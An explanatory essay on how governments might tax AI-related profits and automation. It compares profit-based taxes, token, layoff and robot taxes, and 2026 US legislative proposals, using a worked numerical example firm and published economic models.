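When the example firm adopts AI and keeps its price at 100, its operating profit rises from 22 to 32. Of the 32, 12 is the normal return on its assets of 120 and 20 is pure profit. If the firm has no debt, a 25 percent corporate income tax takes 8, including 3 from the normal return. Governments can exempt the normal return in several ways.

An *excess profits tax* falls on profit above a benchmark. During the Second World War, the United States let companies choose a benchmark based either on their prewar earnings or on their invested capital. The example firm's excess over its earlier earnings is 10, which is its gain from AI. Its excess over a 10 percent return on capital is 20, which also includes the pure profit it was already earning.

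An *allowance for corporate equity* lets a company deduct a set return on its shareholders' capital from its taxable profit every year. Belgium and Italy had one and later abolished it. At a 10 percent return, the example firm deducts 12 and pays a quarter of the remaining 20, or 5, in tax. At 5 percent, it would pay 6.5.

Under a *cash-flow tax*, a firm deducts the full price of an asset in the year it buys it, and afterward deducts neither depreciation nor interest. When the example firm buys its assets for 120, its tax bill falls by 30, so the government has in effect paid a quarter of the cost. The firm then spends 6 a year on replacements and pays 8 in tax on the remaining 32. Of that tax, 3 is a 10 percent return on the government's 30. The other 5 is the tax on pure profit, the same as with the 10 percent allowance, but nobody has to choose a rate of return.

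Under the allowance and the cash-flow tax, the firm keeps three-quarters of its pure profit whatever it does, so the price and amount of automation that maximized its profit before the tax still do. Its customers continue to pay 100. A firm that used no AI and earned the same 20 by dividing the market with its rivals would also owe 5.

### Why the tax base depends on unrecorded capital

An excess profits tax based on capital has to deal with investment that accountants don't record. The software company that spends 20 a year on R&D reports a profit of 20 and has no recorded capital, so a 50 percent tax would take 10. If the tax office counted past R&D as capital, the tax would be 6.7 if R&D loses 30 percent of its value a year, and zero if it loses 10 percent. If the law also counted goodwill as capital, the owners could eliminate the whole taxable profit by selling the company.

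Under a permanent tax with a constant rate, the treatment of R&D would matter less. A company that deducts its R&D immediately gives up later allowances, but the early deduction is worth just as much. But governments tend to introduce excess profits taxes after profits have risen. By then, the company has already deducted its R&D at a low rate, and it pays a high rate on the resulting income.

A cash-flow tax doesn't require a figure for capital. The software company deducts its 20 when it spends the money, whether on servers, staff training or a failed model, so nobody has to decide what counts as an asset or how fast it wears out. The timing problem remains for investments made before the tax began, unless the government allows some deduction for them.

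The treatment of losses also matters. In the example of the ten companies, each spends 20 on a product, and one succeeds and brings in 220 a year later. Under a 25 percent cash-flow tax with refunds for losses, the government pays out 50 at the start and collects 55 from the winner. Investors put in 150 and get back 165, the same 10 percent return as without the tax. Without refunds, they put in 200, the winner pays 50 on its profit of 200, and they get back only 170. Refunds to AI companies would be hard to defend politically. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. Under a cash-flow tax with refunds, the Treasury could send them money.

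In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) support taxing rents such as monopoly profits in AI and the income from datasets that nobody can replicate, because a tax on rents doesn't discourage investment. They concede that rents are hard to distinguish from normal returns in practice.

Companies can also move profit abroad. If the example firm transfers its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and pays the subsidiary a license fee of 15 a year, its pure profit at home drops from 20 to 5. In 2016, US House Republicans proposed a cash-flow tax based on where customers are. It would have removed the deduction for payments to foreign suppliers, so the license fee would not have lowered the firm's tax.

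### When there is no profit to tax

A tax on pure profit can miss AI's effect on workers. If competition pushed the example firm's price down to 80, its profit and tax would both be zero, even though it had cut its wage bill by 20.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) reaches a similar result for a whole economy. Unless AI companies have some lasting rent, competition drives the net return on AI capital to zero, and corporate and robot taxes capture little of the value that AI creates. The simulation assumes a rent equal to a quarter of the value added in AI-intensive work. It bases that figure on the markup estimates of De Loecker and colleagues, which are disputed, so its revenue forecasts depend on whether those estimates are right.

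Even if the AI supplier is a monopoly, a tax on its profit may not at first raise enough to compensate the workers who lose from AI. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which some workers compete with AI and others help to build it. Early on, the losses of the workers who compete with AI grow faster than the monopoly's profit, so to compensate them the government also has to tax the workers who build AI, whose wages are rising. Later the profit overtakes the losses and a profit tax is enough.

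### Measuring the work that AI replaced

Governments could tax the replacement of workers directly, but they would first have to measure it. Suppose they choose between a layoff tax of 25 percent on the fall in a firm's wage bill, a token tax of 10 percent on its AI spending, and a 25 percent tax on its pure profit. The table applies each tax to the example firm, first when it holds its price at 100 and then when it cuts its price to 88.9 and doubles its sales.

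| Tax | Price stays at 100 | Price falls to 88.9, sales double |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff tax | 5 | 0 |
| Token tax | 1 | 2 |
| Tax on pure profit | 5 | 4.4 |

The layoff tax collects nothing in the second case because the wage bill rises from 45 to 50, although without AI it would have been 90. The tax office can observe the people a firm dismissed but not those it would otherwise have hired. A new company that relied on AI from the start would never pay the tax. It would also encourage existing firms to wait for people to leave instead of dismissing them.

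AI spending is easier to observe, but it is a poor measure of lost work. Only one of the three customers that each pay an AI supplier $10 million replaced workers. A 10 percent token tax would still cost each customer $1 million if the supplier passed it on. The tax would also do little to stop the replacement. The example firm saves 20 in wages by spending 10 on AI, so it would go back to hiring only if the tax exceeded 100 percent.

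The same sentence can also produce a different number of tokens depending on the model and the language, as Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) point out in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. They propose a separate rate for each family of models and would have cloud companies check the counts. If a check failed, the cloud company would apply a rate based on average use, and only then inspect the model itself. Firms that run a model on their own computers remain an open problem.

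Irwin and colleagues would tax AI that consumers buy and exempt AI that businesses use as an input. Korinek and Lockwood agree, because a tax on business use would compound through the supply chain. The example firm would owe nothing under this design. Such a token tax would work as a sales tax on chatbots, largely unrelated to whether firms replace workers.

That suits Korinek and Lockwood's purpose, which is to replace lost revenue. About three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor. A 15 percent payroll tax would bring in 6.75 from the example firm before it adopts AI and 3.75 afterward. A 10 percent sales tax would bring in 10 both times if the price stayed at 100. They would therefore move taxation toward consumption while people are still the main consumers. If AI systems one day ran companies and reinvested nearly everything they earned, there would be little consumption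 or profit to tax, and governments might have to tax the resources those systems accumulate. (Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.)

### The case for taxing automation anyway

Some economists support taxing automation even if it raises little revenue. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) note that a government can see what people earn but not what they could earn, so if it gives generous support to people on low incomes, some highly paid workers will cut their hours to qualify. A robot tax reduces this incentive by narrowing the wage gap between routine and skilled work, which lets the government be more generous to routine workers.

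In the 2020 version of their model, the best tax on robots is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next and 0.6 percent in the one after. It then drops to zero because the routine workers who could no longer change occupation have retired. Younger people can still choose other skills, and the government does not want to discourage them from doing so.

Costinot and Werning's *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2022) uses the same reasoning with fewer assumptions. Its formula relies on estimates of how robots change wages at different income levels. The best tax in the published study is 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*, compared with 3.78 to 6.42 percent in an April 2022 draft. The best tax can also fall as machines improve, even if inequality rises. At 3.7 percent, the example firm would pay 0.37 on its AI service and keep using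 it. Only tasks on which AI saves very little would go back to people.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) argue in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that the existing tax system already pushes firms to automate too much. They estimate that taxes on labor average about 25 percent, while taxes on equipment and software have fallen to about 5 percent. Suppose these taxes add 25 percent to the cost of labor and 5 percent to the cost of software. A task that a person can do for 10 then costs the firm 12.5, while software that does it for 11 costs 11.55. The firm chooses the software even though it uses more resources. They calculate that optimal taxes on labor and capital would raise employment by 4.02 percent and labor's share by 0.78 percentage points. They recommend a separate automation tax only if the government can't adjust labor and capital taxes in this way.

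The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that this argument leaves out what workers do next. A cashier replaced by a self-checkout machine may move to more productive work. How much that matters depends on how quickly people find such work, which the tax rates alone don't measure.

### When competition makes firms automate too much

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, give a different reason for a tax. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces them reduces spending on its whole industry's products. It keeps all of the cost saving but bears only part of the lost sales. If $s$ is the saving on each automated task, $\ell$ the industry's lost sales per task, $N$ the number of firms and $k$ a measure of how much harder each further task is to automate, each firm automates a share

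$$\alpha = \frac{s-\tau-\ell/N}{k}$$

of its tasks, where $\tau$ is a tax per automated task. Firms acting together would count the full loss $\ell$. A tax of $\ell(1-1/N)$ charges each firm for the part of the loss that falls on its rivals.

Suppose a worker costs 100 per task and AI costs 30. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30 percent of their pay. Each automated task then saves the firm 70 and reduces the industry's sales by 35. The table sets $k$ at 100.

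| Firms in the industry | Share of tasks automated | Tax that corrects it, per task | Gain in profit per task, without the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 17.5 | 4.6 |
| 7 | 65% | 30 | 1.6 |
| Very many | 70% | 35 | 0 |

More competition increases excess automation, contrary to the usual account of market power. A monopolist automates to the level that maximizes the industry's profits, and breaking it up would increase layoffs. The model also implies that automation in highly competitive industries should raise profits little or not at all, so it cannot explain high margins there.

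A tax on profit has no effect on automation in this model because it takes the same fraction of every dollar the firm could save. Only a tax on each automated task changes how much a firm automates. Setting the tax rate requires only industry-wide figures, but collecting the tax requires knowing how much each firm has automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that tax offices could estimate this from payroll records and AI purchases, but payroll records don't show the workers a firm never hired.

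Their result also depends heavily on where the saved money goes. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profit on the industry's products. With the numbers above, the problem disappears if they spend half of it there, as workers do with their wages. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little and the right policy would be a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe their result as a vulnerability that may still be too small to detect.

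### Slower adoption and moves abroad

Critics of AI taxes worry most about investment. Korinek and Lockwood compare a tax on computing power to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Muresianu's *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* also opposes special AI taxes and favors taxing consumption. Supporters can answer that a small tax stops only the automation that saves firms the least, and that Acemoglu and colleagues find such automation displaces workers without raising productivity much. That defense works much better for a tax of 1 to 4 percent than for a tax of 35 percent of the wage.

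Companies can also avoid a tax by moving. Adam Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, argues that very high rates would push AI development abroad, and that even if they didn't, a 100 percent tax would not cover the US federal deficit. Irwin and colleagues answer that governments should tax AI where customers use it, wherever the servers are. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest border adjustments like those for carbon, because a firm could otherwise avoid an automation tax by doing the automated work in another country. Such adjustments would be difficult to apply to services, since a customs officer can inspect a shipment of steel but not the work behind a foreign company's legal advice.

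### What the 2026 proposals measure

The main US proposals of 2026 mostly use quantities that are easy to count. *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* (Leddy) describes several of the bills, and *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (PYMNTS, 2026) covers Senator Bernie Sanders's bill.

| Proposal | What the amount depends on |
|---|---|
| Sanders: one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies | Shares |
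| Senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden: end immediate write-offs for data centers | Cost of equipment |
| Wyden: tax on data center operators | Gross receipts |
| Representative Greg Casar: tax on tokens | Tokens and the national unemployment rate |
| Representative Andrea Salinas: 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on data centers | Electricity |
| OpenAI: possible measures on "sustained AI-driven return" | Profit, and whether AI caused it |

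None of the lawmakers' proposals measures pure profit or replaced labor. The half that the government would take under Sanders's tax includes the value of ordinary capital as well as expected pure profit. Casar's bill comes closest to taxing lost jobs, but its rate depends on unemployment, which also rises in ordinary recessions, so the rate could change for reasons unrelated to AI. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that the bill would pay for work in construction, child care and elder care.

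Salinas expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies about 176 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. Utilities already meter data centers' electricity, but some of it powers email and video streaming. Faivre and Cen discuss how hard it is to separate AI's share in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They also report that Virginia has approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use.

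Jackson and Kanik quote OpenAI's suggestion alongside a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that redistribution would involve taxes "maybe specifically on the AI companies". Taxing AI companies requires a definition of an AI company, and taxing AI-driven returns also requires a judgment about what caused those returns.

For the example firm, there is no single way to make that judgment, because its profit of 20 depended on both AI and weak competition. A 50 percent tax would be 5 if it covered only the 10 that AI added, and 10 if it covered the full 20 that stronger competition would have removed. The firm would argue for the smaller tax base. It could also hire a contractor to run the AI, which would turn its AI spending into an ordinary service fee.

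### The cost of taxing the wrong thing

A government that mistakes innovation for monopoly can stop useful projects. Suppose the example firm must spend 20 on reorganizing its work before AI can raise its profit by 10 a year, and it expects rivals to copy it after three years. At a 10 percent required return, the three years of extra profit are worth 24.9, so the project is worthwhile. A 25 percent tax on the extra profit, with no deduction for the 20, cuts that value to 18.7, and the firm drops the project. Its customers then miss the lower price that would have come once rivals copied it. Under a cash-flow tax at the same rate, the government would share the cost as well as the profit, so the firm would pay 15 for a return worth 18.7 and go ahead.

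Suppose another firm earns the same extra 10 a year because exclusive contracts shut out its rivals. If the government mistakes this for efficiency and does not tax it, the government loses 2.5 a year for as long as the contracts last. The larger loss falls on customers who would buy at 90 but not at 100. A profit tax would not help them because it does not change the firm's most profitable price, but removing the contracts would. If the government also paid the 3 percent adoption subsidy from the San Francisco Fed model, the firm would receive another 3 a year on revenue of 100.

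Taxing AI use carries a further risk if the supplier has market power. Lehr and Restrepo argue that a supplier with a high markup already restricts AI use, so a tax would mainly hurt consumers. Suppose AI does a task at a real cost of 5. If the supplier charges 5, a 10 percent tax raises the price to 5.5. The tax then keeps people doing tasks that cost them between 5 and 5.5, which wastes at most 0.5 per task. If the supplier charges 10 and passes the tax on in full, the price rises to 11. The tax then keeps people doing tasks that cost them between 10 and 11, which wastes between 5 and 6 per task. Costinot and Werning recommend robot taxes of a few percent, but their model assumes that every firm is competitive.
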